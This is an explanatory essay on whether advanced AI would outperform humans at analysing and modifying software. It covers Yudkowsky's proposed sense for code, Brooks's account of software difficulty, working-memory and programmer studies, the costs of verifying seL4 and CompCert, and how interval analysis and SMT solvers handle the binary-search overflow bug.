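# Would advanced AI outperform humans at formally analysing and modifying complex software?

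## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would outperform humans at analysing and modifying software starts from the limits of human memory and reasoning. People can keep only a few things in mind at once and make mistakes in long chains of reasoning, while large programs contain millions of instructions, and an error in one of them can matter. On this argument, an AI would not share these limits, and its designers could give it faculties for reading code that people lack. The strongest form of the claim is that humans could not make up for the AI's advantage with tools, more people or more time. The argument is older than the language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that programmers now use, and its fullest early statement dates from 2002.

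### Programs, and proofs about them

A program is a set of exact instructions written in a programming language. A small program can fit on a page, but an operating system or a web browser has millions of lines, written by thousands of people over many years, and probably nobody has read all of them. The connections between the parts are a bigger problem than the size. A line in one file often depends on an assumption that another programmer made years earlier in a different file, and perhaps never wrote down.

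Programmers mostly check their work by testing, which means running the program on some inputs and looking at the output. This covers only a tiny fraction of what a program can do. A routine that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years to cover them all. Formal analysis covers all the cases at once by reasoning mathematically about the program. It needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof.

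The Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...) is simple enough to show the whole procedure. The specification is F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, and F(n) = F(n−1) + F(n−2) for every larger n. A recursive program copies this almost word for word. To find F(n), it calls itself to find F(n−1) and F(n−2), then adds the results. An iterative program looks very different from the specification. It starts with the pair (0, 1), replaces (a, b) with (b, a+b) n times, and returns the first number of the pair.

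A proof that the iterative program is correct uses an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point. Here the invariant is that after k rounds the pair equals (F(k), F(k+1)). It holds at the start, when k is 0. If it holds after k rounds, the next round produces (F(k+1), F(k) + F(k+1)). The specification defines that second number as F(k+2), so the invariant still holds. It therefore holds after every round, and after n rounds the program returns F(n). The proof covers every n, but like any such proof it is only reliable if it describes the machine accurately. This one assumes that numbers can grow without limit, which they usually cannot do on a real machine. For example, F(47) is 2,971,215,073, which is too large for an ordinary signed 32-bit number.

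People write longer proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks each step. A small core, called the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects each inference. Because the checker is small and strict, readers don't need to trust the person or program that wrote the proof.

Program analysis means automatically deriving facts about a program's behaviour from its code or its runs, for example that a particular divisor can never be zero. An agent, as the word is now used, is a language model that repeatedly proposes a change or a proof step, calls a tool such as a compiler or a proof checker, and responds to the output.

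### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that machines would outperform humans at programming, as part of a much larger theory of how to build a mind. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper circulated as a draft for some years before Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published it in their 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*.

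He begins with what the ordinary programs of his day already do better than people. They repeat a task endlessly without boredom. They execute long sequences of simple steps far faster than neurons, whose limit he puts at about 200 steps a second. They also carry out long, complex tasks without the errors that people make through distraction or "short-term memory overflow". The quoted phrase refers to what psychologists call working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. A programmer who follows a value through six functions may have forgotten a condition from the second by the time they reach the sixth, and may not notice.

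Yudkowsky then warns that these advantages "will not necessarily carry over to real AI". He writes that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. The traits that matter would exist at a much higher level of organisation than the chips and code, so nobody should infer the mind's character from that of its parts.

People who repeat the argument tend to leave out this important warning. A pocket calculator never drops a digit, but a mind running on similar chips might still lose track of its reasoning. If the warning is right, human forgetfulness is not by itself a reason to expect an AI to be less forgetful. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might still gain the strengths of plain software by writing ordinary program functions into its own thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could add a search routine to his intuitive view of the board. People can also write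 and run a search routine, but they have to use it through a keyboard and a screen. How much an AI would gain by avoiding that step is an empirical question, and the 2002 paper has no data on it.

Yudkowsky also describes a way for software to outperform people that requires hardly any intelligence. An optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code, may do worse than a skilled person on a short stretch where speed is critical. It does better overall because it works equally hard on every line, while most programmers find the work very dull and have more useful things to do. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to work this thoroughly on higher levels of a program's design. This seems the safest part of his case, since it requires only sustained effort and speed.

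The rest of the case concerns perception. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and paints one pixel at a time. People evolved to see objects and faces, not machine code, so they rely on abstract reasoning and compilers to program, and he takes the fragility of software as a sign of how awkwardly they do it. A mind with a proper sense for code might therefore beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still "relatively primitive". This is the boldest step in the argument, and it implies that AI could surpass people at software early, before it matched them in everything else.

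### A sensory modality for code

Yudkowsky (2000) had already described the proposed faculty in *What is a codic cortex?*, a message to a mailing list. A person reading a program for playing tic-tac-toe goes line by line and builds up an argument that the whole thing plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the parts correspond and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of about the code itself. An AI with a sense for code would take in all of the code and its higher-level features together, but even in this early sketch it could do so only "to the limits of working memory".

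The features would come in layers, as they do in vision. A low-level feature might be that a line follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without first checking that it points to anything. Another would be that code elsewhere in the program guarantees that it always does. Higher-level features would include qualities such as modularity. Yudkowsky suggests that one way to build such a perception is to run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and form a blurred statistical picture of what the line does. Existing tools do some of these things separately. He says a compiler or a decompiler would not count as a sense for code, because a sense has to pass information to a larger mind that forms concepts from what it perceives.

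In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky uses colour vision to work out which features such a sense should pick out. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along some five to seven dimensions, so the human eye's three colour channels are too few to tell them all apart. But natural daylight varies in only three ways, so three channels are what the eye needs to cancel out the lighting and see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky, who takes this account from the psychologist Roger Shepard, concludes that a sense is above all a device for finding what stays the same while appearances change, as when we see that a chess pawn tipped to one side is still the same pawn.

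The Fibonacci programs are his equivalent for code. He asks what features a mind would have to extract to perceive the recursive and iterative versions as "the same piece of code". A person can show that they are the same by reasoning, for instance with the invariant given above. The mind he imagines would see them as one algorithm in two orientations, without such reasoning.

Whether the two programs count as the same depends on the purpose, though. To compute F(40), the simple recursive program calls itself more than 330 million times, while the iterative one runs its loop 40 times. Anyone who cares only about the answer can treat them as one program, but they are very different for an engineer whose server has to respond in a tenth of a second. A useful sense for code would need to register both that the programs give the same answer and that one takes far more steps.

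A more serious objection is that sight works by discarding detail. We can ignore the small differences between patches of a white wall because they don't matter, but few details of code can be ignored safely. Writing "less than or equal to" where the programmer needed "less than" can open a program to an intruder, and a form of perception that discarded this difference would miss what a reviewer is looking for. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest deliberately wrote code that looked innocent on inspection but misbehaved.

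Yudkowsky's proposal already contains part of the answer, because it treats a small detail such as an unchecked pointer as a feature to perceive, much as the eye picks out an edge. He argues in the 2002 paper that a modality which handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information, since human vision also copes only with the orderly scenes found in nature. He leaves completely general methods to deliberate analysis. This division of labour is reasonable, but it limits the larger claim. Perception could give an AI a fast grasp of ordinary code and a good idea of where to look, but certainty about a particular program would still have to come from proof.

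Nobody had built a sense for code when Yudkowsky wrote, and he argued for it by analogy. He ranked it as the hardest of three senses that a young AI might start with, after one for colliding billiard balls and one for a Go board, and he expected programmers to design it by hand. He also gave a rough scale for how well a system understands code. At the lowest stage, the system rewrites code without changing the algorithm, as a compiler does. At the next, it grasps what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common, which he judged out of reach for the AI of 2002. At later stages, it invents new algorithms and eventually works on its own design.

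### Brooks's account of why software is hard

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) included the idea in a general survey of the possible advantages of minds that run on computers. Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, sorted these into better hardware, self-improvement, easier co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He gave the sense for code as an example of a new mental module, a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. His argument for modules came partly from computer science, where many problems that are intractable in general can be solved by algorithms that exploit the regularities of a special case. He added that more parallel hardware could act like a larger working memory, and that a digital mind need not get bored or tired.

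To explain why programming in particular might benefit, Sotala drew on *No Silver Bullet* (1986), a classic essay on software engineering by Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the means of expression, such as clumsy languages, slow machines and tools that do not fit together. Essential difficulties come from the software's interlocking concepts, which stay the same however they are written down. Brooks listed four essential difficulties. Software is complex, with hardly any two parts alike. It must conform to arbitrary interfaces that other people designed. It must keep changing to suit users and new machines, and it is invisible.

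Of the difficulties Brooks lists, Sotala uses invisibility. An architect can spot a missing door by looking at a floor plan, but software does not exist in space. Brooks points out that drawing its structure produces several overlapping diagrams, which show things like the order of execution, the movement of data, dependencies or timing. No single picture shows the whole, so people cannot use some of their strongest mental tools.

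Software's lack of geometry is a difficulty partly because people think so well in pictures. A mind with a sense for code, which perceived program structure directly, might hardly notice the lack. Yudkowsky and Sotala are in effect claiming that one of Brooks's essential difficulties is an accident of the human reader. This is plausible, though no measurement supports it. The claim does not extend easily to the other three difficulties. A strange interface is strange to every reader, and users will still want something different next year. Complexity is an intermediate case. A larger memory would help with it, but Brooks warns that descriptions which leave out a program's complexity often leave out its essence, which counts against any sense for code that works by simplifying.

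Brooks's conclusion about productivity rests on simple arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it completely multiplies output by 1/(1−*a*). A share of one half gives a doubling. A tenfold gain requires a share of nine tenths, and he doubted that the accidental share was still so high. His forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement covered only the following decade, which ended long ago. The arithmetic still limits the gain from an AI that only writes down human designs faster, but not from one that also does the designing.

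Only some of Brooks's doubts about AI still apply. He had in mind the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, which are a poor guide to present-day systems. But he also held that the hard part of building software is deciding what one wants to say, and in the 1987 printing of the essay he applied this to formal verification. Proofs took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs. Even a perfect proof, he added, establishes only that a program meets its specification, and the hardest part of the job is arriving at a complete and consistent specification. Clients usually do not know what they want until they have tried a version of it. Making proofs easier would therefore solve the problem of labour but not the problem of specification.

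Sotala calls the new senses speculative and says that most of the advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, which may turn out to be false. He also reports Bach's objection that corporations and universities are already agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would add to their power without changing its kind. Sotala replies that organisations can add people but cannot make them think faster or give them new mental modules, and that organisations grow less efficient with size. Bach's objection is especially strong for software, because organisations rather than lone programmers build and maintain large programs.

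### The premises

The claim bundles together several statements, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

1. **People are badly limited at this work.** The existence of faulty programs does not establish this. Limits of memory and attention have to cause a good share of the faults, and the remedies that programmers already use, such as dividing a program into small parts, have to fall well short of making up for them.

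2. **Machines can do the analysis.** There must be procedures that establish useful facts about large programs at a bearable cost. If people have to supply every specification by hand, the machine has taken over only part of the task.

3. **AI systems lack the human limits.** Yudkowsky's own warning applies here. Ordinary programs do not get distracted, but whether a language model does is a question for experiment.

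4. **The skill extends to changing software.** An analyst can be right about a program and leave it untouched. Someone who modifies it has to add the new behaviour and preserve all the old behaviour that others rely on, including behaviour that no document mentions. Arguments about AI systems that improve themselves need this premise too, with the AI's own code as the program.

5. **The resulting lead is decisive.** The fair comparison is with a well-organised team that has the best available tools, since that is who maintains important software. This premise sits uneasily with the second one. A proof checker works for anyone who runs it, so the more of the analysis ordinary tools can do, the less an AI gains over people who use the same tools. A decisive lead would have to come from what the tools leave over: finding the proof, choosing the specification, and deciding what to change.

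## How far do human limits hold people back in analysing software?

Yudkowsky's phrase "short-term memory overflow" refers to a limit that psychologists have measured since the nineteenth century. Most of the measurements come from people repeating lists of digits or words, which is very different from reading a program. The argument that human limits hold people back in analysing software therefore also needs evidence from programmers and from the few projects that have proved substantial programs correct by hand.

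### How much a person can hold in mind

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits (0s and 1s) or about five short English words. A word picked at random from a thousand carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people should have managed only one word, or perhaps two. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a fixed number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

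People can get round this limit by learning to make the chunks bigger. Miller describes how the experimenter Sidney Smith trained himself to group binary digits and give each group a new name. In groups of three, 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1, and so on up to 7 for 111. The eighteen digits 101000100111001110 then shrink to 504716, which most people can remember. After much practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who had studied a scheme like this for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than the larger groups should have allowed. Miller thought the renaming had to be almost automatic, or people would lose the next group while still working on the last one.

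Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in several kinds of experiment by coincidence. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected evidence that people hold only about four chunks on average when experimenters stop them from rehearsing or grouping the items. He defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. For example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS can remember the letters FBICBSIBMIRS as four chunks instead of twelve separate letters.

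Psychologists still disagree about the nature of the limit, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes its definition and measurement as a matter of debate. Some think that memories fade with time and that working memory has no fixed size, while others think that different kinds of material have separate limits. The dispute hardly affects the argument about software, because on any of these accounts people can hold in mind far fewer facts than a large program depends on.

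The way working memory fails probably matters more to a programmer than its exact capacity. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly answered with another word from the same list and very rarely with one from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of which one belonged where. If the same is true of code, a programmer following several variables will tend to give one variable the value of another, and may not notice the mistake.

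Tracing a program also requires people to hold both the original items and intermediate results in short-term memory. Cowan excludes such tasks from his estimates because the two compete for the same space. Someone running the iterative Fibonacci program in their head must remember the two current numbers, the count of rounds so far and the count required, which makes four items before they start on the next sum. But pencil and paper solve this problem completely, so we can infer little from the four-item limit alone about what a programmer at a desk can do.

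### Recalling normal and scrambled code

In *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior*, Shneiderman (1976) gave 79 people three minutes to memorise a 20-line FORTRAN program and four minutes to write it down. They also tried to memorise 17 lines from a different program, shuffled into a random order. The table gives the average number of lines that each group got right.

| Experience | Working program (20 lines) | Scrambled lines (17 lines) |
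|---|---|---|
| None with FORTRAN (42 people) | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| End of a first course (10) | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking more advanced courses (18) | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty (9) | 17.3 | 6.4 |

Experience more than doubled the score on the working program but added only about two lines on the scrambled one. The working program starts by setting four totals to zero, which an experienced reader can remember as a single fact and use to rebuild the four lines. The scrambled program has few such patterns.

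Critics objected that the two programs had different contents and lengths. Shneiderman then used a single 74-line program, either in order or shuffled, and gave people 15 minutes to study it. Experienced graduate students recalled 24.8 lines in order and 18.9 shuffled. The gap was smaller than he had hoped, apparently because people scored well by writing down the many nearly identical lines. Even with the program in order, these students recalled only about a third of it, and 74 lines is very short by professional standards.

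McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, found the same pattern with 53 people and a 31-line program, although only six of the 53 were experts, three for each version. In a second experiment, to study what the experts had learned, the researchers had people memorise 21 keywords of the language ALGOL W and recite them many times, then inferred each person's groupings from the order. Some beginners grouped the words by first letter or strung them into a story. The experts grouped them by their use in programs, and their groupings were very similar.

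Experience therefore helps programmers remember code in roughly the way that renaming helped Smith remember binary digits. It may help less with finding faults. McKeithen and colleagues note that earlier studies had linked skill or experience to the time people needed to get a program written and running, but not to the time they took to debug, modify or understand a new one. One possible reason is that a chunk records what similar code usually does, so a reader who recognises a familiar loop can easily miss that this one stops a step too early. The earlier objection to an artificial sense for code was that perception works by discarding detail, and this applies to human expertise too.

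### Programmers at work

Professional programmers spend more time understanding software than writing it. In *Measuring program comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded 3,148 working hours of computer activity by 78 developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies. Their software sorted the activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and other work. Comprehension took about 58% of the time on average. Earlier estimates were 35%, from an experiment with 10 people, and 70%, from 18 people, only seven of them professionals.

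The 58% is inferred from keyboard and mouse activity, because understanding can't be recorded directly. For example, a drifting mouse counted as a sign of reading. The figure also doesn't show how much of that time a better memory would save, since a reader with perfect recall would still have to read the code. Two of the comparisons are more informative. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones, as the chunking experiments would suggest. Developers maintaining an existing system spent a larger share than those building a new one, and important software spends most of its life in maintenance.

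Brain imaging somewhat supports Yudkowsky's claim that people have no special faculty for code. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 people reading short programs in Python, a text-based language, and 19 reading ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Each person predicted what the programs would do. On other trials, they solved the same kind of problem written in ordinary sentences, so the researchers could separate reading the code from solving the problem. The researchers used a separate test of memory for the positions of squares to locate the brain's general-purpose network for demanding tasks.

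Code strongly activated this general network, in both hemispheres and for both languages. The brain's language regions responded weakly to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr. Ivanova and colleagues found no part of the general network that specialised in code. Their participants averaged only about six years of programming experience, and the researchers accept that specialised regions might appear with longer practice or finer measurement. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports scans of 15 programmers with 5 to 22 years of experience. It also found that code relies on part of the general network, overlapping with the areas used for formal logic.

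These scans show which brain regions people use to read code, but not that those regions are bad at it. The accuracy scores are more direct evidence of human limits. People who qualified as proficient in Python got about 15% of the Python problems wrong, even though the snippets contained at most a simple loop or condition.

### Faults that people miss

People can misread even very short pieces of code. In the language C, the number 013 means eleven, because a leading zero marks a number as base eight. Dan Gopstein and colleagues collected small patterns of this kind in 2017 and called them atoms of confusion. They asked 73 people to work out the results of tiny programs, some containing a pattern and some rewritten without it, and people made significantly more mistakes when the pattern was present. A larger memory would not help someone who doesn't know the rule about leading zeros. But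 the problem is easy to fix, because a team can ban the pattern or have a tool flag it.

Careful readers also miss many ordinary faults. In a 1987 experiment by Victor Basili and Richard Selby, 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in small programs, either by reading the code or by using one of two testing methods. The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing, but participants overall found only about half of the faults, even though the programs were short enough to read in one sitting. In a replication ten years later, Marc Roper, Murray Wood and James Miller found that the three methods worked about equally well separately and considerably better in combination. This suggests that different people and methods miss different faults, so a team may find more than one person would.

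People also choose their test cases badly. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason confirmed that each set obeyed the rule, and they became more confident. The real rule was that the numbers had to increase, so trying 1, 2, 50 would have exposed the mistake. Most people announced at least one wrong rule before they found the right one.

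Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and their colleagues found the same habit among people testing software in the 1990s, though experience and fuller specifications reduced it somewhat. A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will test a calendar on 2023 and 2024, and both tests will pass. Only a year such as 1900 or 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year, reveals the fault. Someone with a perfect memory could make this mistake just as easily, because it comes from testing a belief only where it is expected to succeed. The mistake gives no reason to expect a machine to do better, unless the machine chooses its test cases differently.

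### The cost of proof by hand

When people use a proof checker to catch mistakes in their reasoning, human limits affect how long they take to find a proof that the checker accepts.

The best-known figures come from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with memory and the processor. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of the program. At the same rate, a program of a million lines, which most people would consider unremarkable for a modern system, would need more than 2,000 person-years.

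The proof showed that the C code does only what its specification allows, whatever requests other programs make. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code (machine-level instructions) were correct. Verification also found more than a hundred faults in C code that its developers had already tested.

CompCert, a compiler for C, took less work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher in compiler verification, puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The proof shows that if a C program has a well-defined meaning, the assembly code CompCert produces from it behaves as that meaning requires. It does not show that the C program was right to begin with, and CompCert will faithfully translate a faulty program into faulty assembly code.

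Output averaged about 10,000 lines of accepted proof per person-year on seL4 and 14,000 on CompCert, or very roughly 50 lines per working day. The seL4 total somewhat overstates the work a repeat would take. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues, who carried out the verification, reported in 2009 that about nine of the 20 person-years went on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Even so, proving the kernel correct took several times as long as designing and writing it.

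Few people can write such proofs. Kleppmann's guess, which he calls wild, is a few hundred worldwide. He also says that for most systems the expected cost of faults is lower than the cost of proving them absent, partly because users rather than developers bear much of the cost of faults. Verified software is therefore rare partly for economic reasons, so its rarity isn't a direct measure of human ability.

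Experts still run into limits. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that its author spent several months working by hand on the proof for one stage of a compiler, and gave up on a similar proof for another stage because the reasoning was complex and would take too long. The slow part was finding the argument, since a proof assistant already kept track of what remained to be proved.

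### What abstraction, teams and tools can fix

Almost everything so far concerns one person and a short piece of code, but nobody maintains a large system alone from memory. Programmers divide a program into modules, each with an interface that describes what the module does and hides how it does it. Someone who needs a sorted list can call a sorting routine without reading its 200 lines of code. This is like Smith's renaming, except that the programmer writes the new name into the program, where everyone else can use it. Older experiments cited by McKeithen and colleagues found that programs with this kind of structure were easier to modify. The usual explanation was that the structure matches how programmers think, but that rested on intuition.

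The best reply to the first premise is that people can work around their mental limits. This rules out the crudest version of the premise, that people must hold a whole program in mind to understand it. If they had to, there would be no working operating systems. Notes and search tools make up for forgetting, and automatic checkers catch many small mistakes. When people divide the work, a program's total size matters much less than the size of its largest connected piece. For example, nobody had to keep all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof in mind to complete it.

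Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they worked independently, because they tend to miss the same faults. If each reviewer had an even chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, two would find 75% of the faults and seven would find over 99%. In practice, a fault that is hard for one good reviewer to find is usually hard for the next, and reviewers who share a mistaken belief about leap years will all approve the same faulty code. Varying the methods, as in the replication by Roper and his colleagues, should help more than adding people who all work in the same way.

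Dividing software into modules doesn't remove the interactions between them. An interface hides a module's details only as long as those details don't matter elsewhere. Suppose that one module locks the customer accounts and then the transaction log, so that nothing else can change them while it works, and another module locks the log first and then the accounts. Each is correct by itself, but if they run at the same time, each can end up waiting forever for the other. Nobody can find this fault by reading either module alone. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of modules, from 4,950 for a hundred modules to almost half a million for a thousand. Good design keeps most pairs from interacting, but someone still has to know which pairs do interact.

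The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because of guidance software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed to 16 bits, and on Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The software had a good record and experienced organisations had reviewed the project, but the fault lay in how a line of code would behave on the flight path of a rocket that did not exist when the line was written.

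There is little research on how well people handle problems of this size. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, point out that most comprehension studies use short snippets of code. They interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers, and argue that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding code. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* found that the usual measures of how hard code is to understand correlate heavily with the number of lines, so length may account for some earlier findings, even on short snippets.

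Klein and his colleagues reported that one late addition to the seL4 kernel changed less than 5% of the code but affected many other parts, and that repairing the proof took about a person-year. A self-contained change of the same size would have taken much less work. The team had an exact specification and a machine that checked every step, so this person-year is close to a pure measure of how much work it takes people to reason about interactions between parts of the kernel.

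The first premise therefore holds, but in a narrower form than usually stated. Human limits make thorough analysis slow and expensive, and they hinder people most when a fault depends on facts from distant parts of a system. Adding staff is of limited help with such faults, because one person may know how the guidance code stores a number and another may know the rocket's path, but neither has a reason to ask the other.

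## How do machines analyse programs, and what can no analyser decide?

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built tools that take over parts of the reasoning about programs that people find slow and error-prone. The main methods are all older than language models, although language models now drive some of the tools. A single line of code can show how the methods work and differ.

### A fault in one line

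Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch where the value could be. The program keeps the positions of the two ends of the stretch, low and high, and looks at the element in the middle. If that element is too small, the search continues above it, and if it is too large, the search continues below it. Most programmers compute the middle position as

mid = (low + high) / 2

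and drop any fraction.

This line is wrong, as Bloch (2006) explained in *Extra, Extra* on Google's research blog. He had used it in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

An ordinary whole number in Java takes up 32 bits, and the largest is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose that low and high both equal 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Their sum should be 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest number, so it wraps round to the smallest, −2,147,483,648. Half of that is −1,073,741,824, so the program tries to read the element at a negative position, and Java stops it with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable.

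The search can reach this point only in a list of more than 2³⁰ elements. In a list of 2³⁰ + 1 elements, it fails only when the value sought is larger than the second-to-last element. A list of that many 32-bit numbers takes up over four gigabytes, which almost no computer could hold when Bloch wrote the code, so ordinary testing had almost no chance of exposing the fault.

Proof had not exposed it either. Bloch found the same fault in *Programming Pearls*, a 1986 textbook in which Jon Bentley proved his binary search correct and then tested it. Bentley argued that the line sets the middle position to the average of the two ends, rounded down, which is true of mathematical integers but not of 32-bit ones. The earlier Fibonacci proof has the same gap. Proof tools can reproduce the mistake. On the mailing list of Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, a user described a binary search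 whose machine-checked proof relied on an "exact" model of integers, in which numbers never overflow.

One of Bloch's repairs is

mid = low + (high − low) / 2

In school algebra the two formulas are equal, which helps to explain why so many careful readers accepted the first one.

### Ranges instead of values

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. One simple description is an interval, which records the smallest and largest numbers a variable could hold.

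Suppose the analyser can establish only that low and high each lie between 0 and M, where M is 2,147,483,647. For the original line, it adds the two ranges and gets a range from 0 to 2M. Since this extends past M, the analyser correctly raises an alarm.

For the repaired line, the analyser starts with the subtraction. The difference high − low ranges from −M (when high is 0 and low is M) to M (when high is M and low is 0), which fits in 32 bits. Halving it gives a range from −1,073,741,823 to 1,073,741,823, and adding low gives a range from −1,073,741,823 to 3,221,225,470. The upper end is again larger than M, so the analyser raises another alarm, but this one is false. The result could reach 3,221,225,470 only if low were M and high were 2M, which can't happen. The analyser raises the alarm because it stores a separate range for each variable and does not record that low is never larger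 than high.

This trade-off is typical of a sound analysis, which never misses a fault of the kind it covers but may raise false alarms. More detailed descriptions reduce the false alarms. An analyser can record relations between variables as well as ranges, but recording low ≤ high isn't enough here. It shows that the gap between the two is never negative, but the upper end of the final range stays at 3,221,225,470. The analyser also has to work out that low plus half the gap can't exceed low plus the whole gap, which is high. Analysers that track inequalities among any number of variables can do this, but the computation they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

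Loops need another step, because an analyser that followed them round by round could take as long as the program itself. For example, a counter might start at 0 and go up by 1 while it is less than some number n, so its range grows from 0–0 to 0–1 to 0–2. After a few rounds, the analyser jumps to a much wider range, say 0 to some large number M, and checks that another round cannot take the counter outside it. A range that passes this check is called an invariant, and the analyser has found it without human help.

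### Finding an input that fails

An alarm identifies a line that might fail but not an input that would make it fail. Symbolic execution can find such an input. It runs the program on symbols, so low becomes L and high becomes H, and for each path through the code it records what the program has computed and which conditions led there. When it reaches the midpoint line, it has recorded that 0 ≤ L ≤ H. It must then determine whether (L + H) / 2 can be negative in 32-bit arithmetic.

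An SMT solver answers such questions. It is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data, and either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. For machine integers, a common method is to treat every bit as a separate unknown and turn the addition into logical rules about bits. The solver tries values for some bits and works out what follows. If this leads to a contradiction, it records which of the chosen values caused it and never tries that combination again.

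A solver can cover enormous numbers of cases this way. For example, if both numbers are non-negative and the second-highest bit of each is 1, then both are at least 2³⁰ and the sum overflows, whatever the other bits are. By fixing those two bits, the solver covers more than half a billion billion pairs.

The tutorial for Rosette, a programming language with a solver attached, uses this example. Its specification requires that the result lie between low and high, and that the distance from the result up to high equal the distance down to low or exceed it by one. About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs are legal. The solver took 38 milliseconds to find a pair for which the original line breaks the specification. With low at 961,479,682 and high at 1,386,118,144, that line returns −973,684,735. The solver then took 160 milliseconds to prove that the repaired line meets the specification for every legal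 pair.

The tutorial also has the solver write its own repair, using only fast operations such as addition and bit shifts. The solver finds a formula that Bloch had also recommended: add the two numbers, then shift the bits of the sum one place to the right. This works because the sum always fits in 32 bits if the highest bit is read as part of the number instead of as a minus sign. So even without a language model, a machine can modify code and prove the new version correct, provided that the code is a single line and someone has written the specification.

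Solvers are also sensitive to how a question is written. The tutorial restates the specification in an equivalent form that mixes 32-bit numbers with unlimited integers, and after ten minutes the solver had not decided whether the repaired line met it. *Towards Performance Interfaces for SMT Solvers* (Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel, 2024) describes solvers running out of time on seemingly easy questions because someone had renamed the variables or reordered the statements. Much of the skill in using a solver is putting the question in a form it can handle, so an AI that was better at this than a person would get more answers from the same solver.

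### Proving the repaired search

The solver's proof assumes that 0 ≤ low ≤ high when the program reaches the line. Showing that this always holds requires reasoning about the whole loop, which requires an invariant. Let n ≤ M be the number of elements in the list. The invariant is that at the start of every round, low is at least 0 and high is at most n − 1.

It holds at the beginning, when low is 0 and high is n − 1. The program starts a round only if low ≤ high, and the proof for that round goes as follows:

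1. The gap high − low is at least 0 and at most high, so the subtraction cannot overflow.
2. Half the gap, rounded down, lies between 0 and the whole gap.
3. Therefore low plus half the gap lies between low and high. The addition cannot overflow, and mid is a real position in the list.
4. The program then sets low to mid + 1 or high to mid − 1, unless it has found the value. Since mid lies between 0 and n − 1, the new low is at least 1 and at most n, and the new high is at most n − 2. The invariant still holds.

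The search also has to end. Each round raises low or lowers high by at least one, so the gap shrinks until low passes high.

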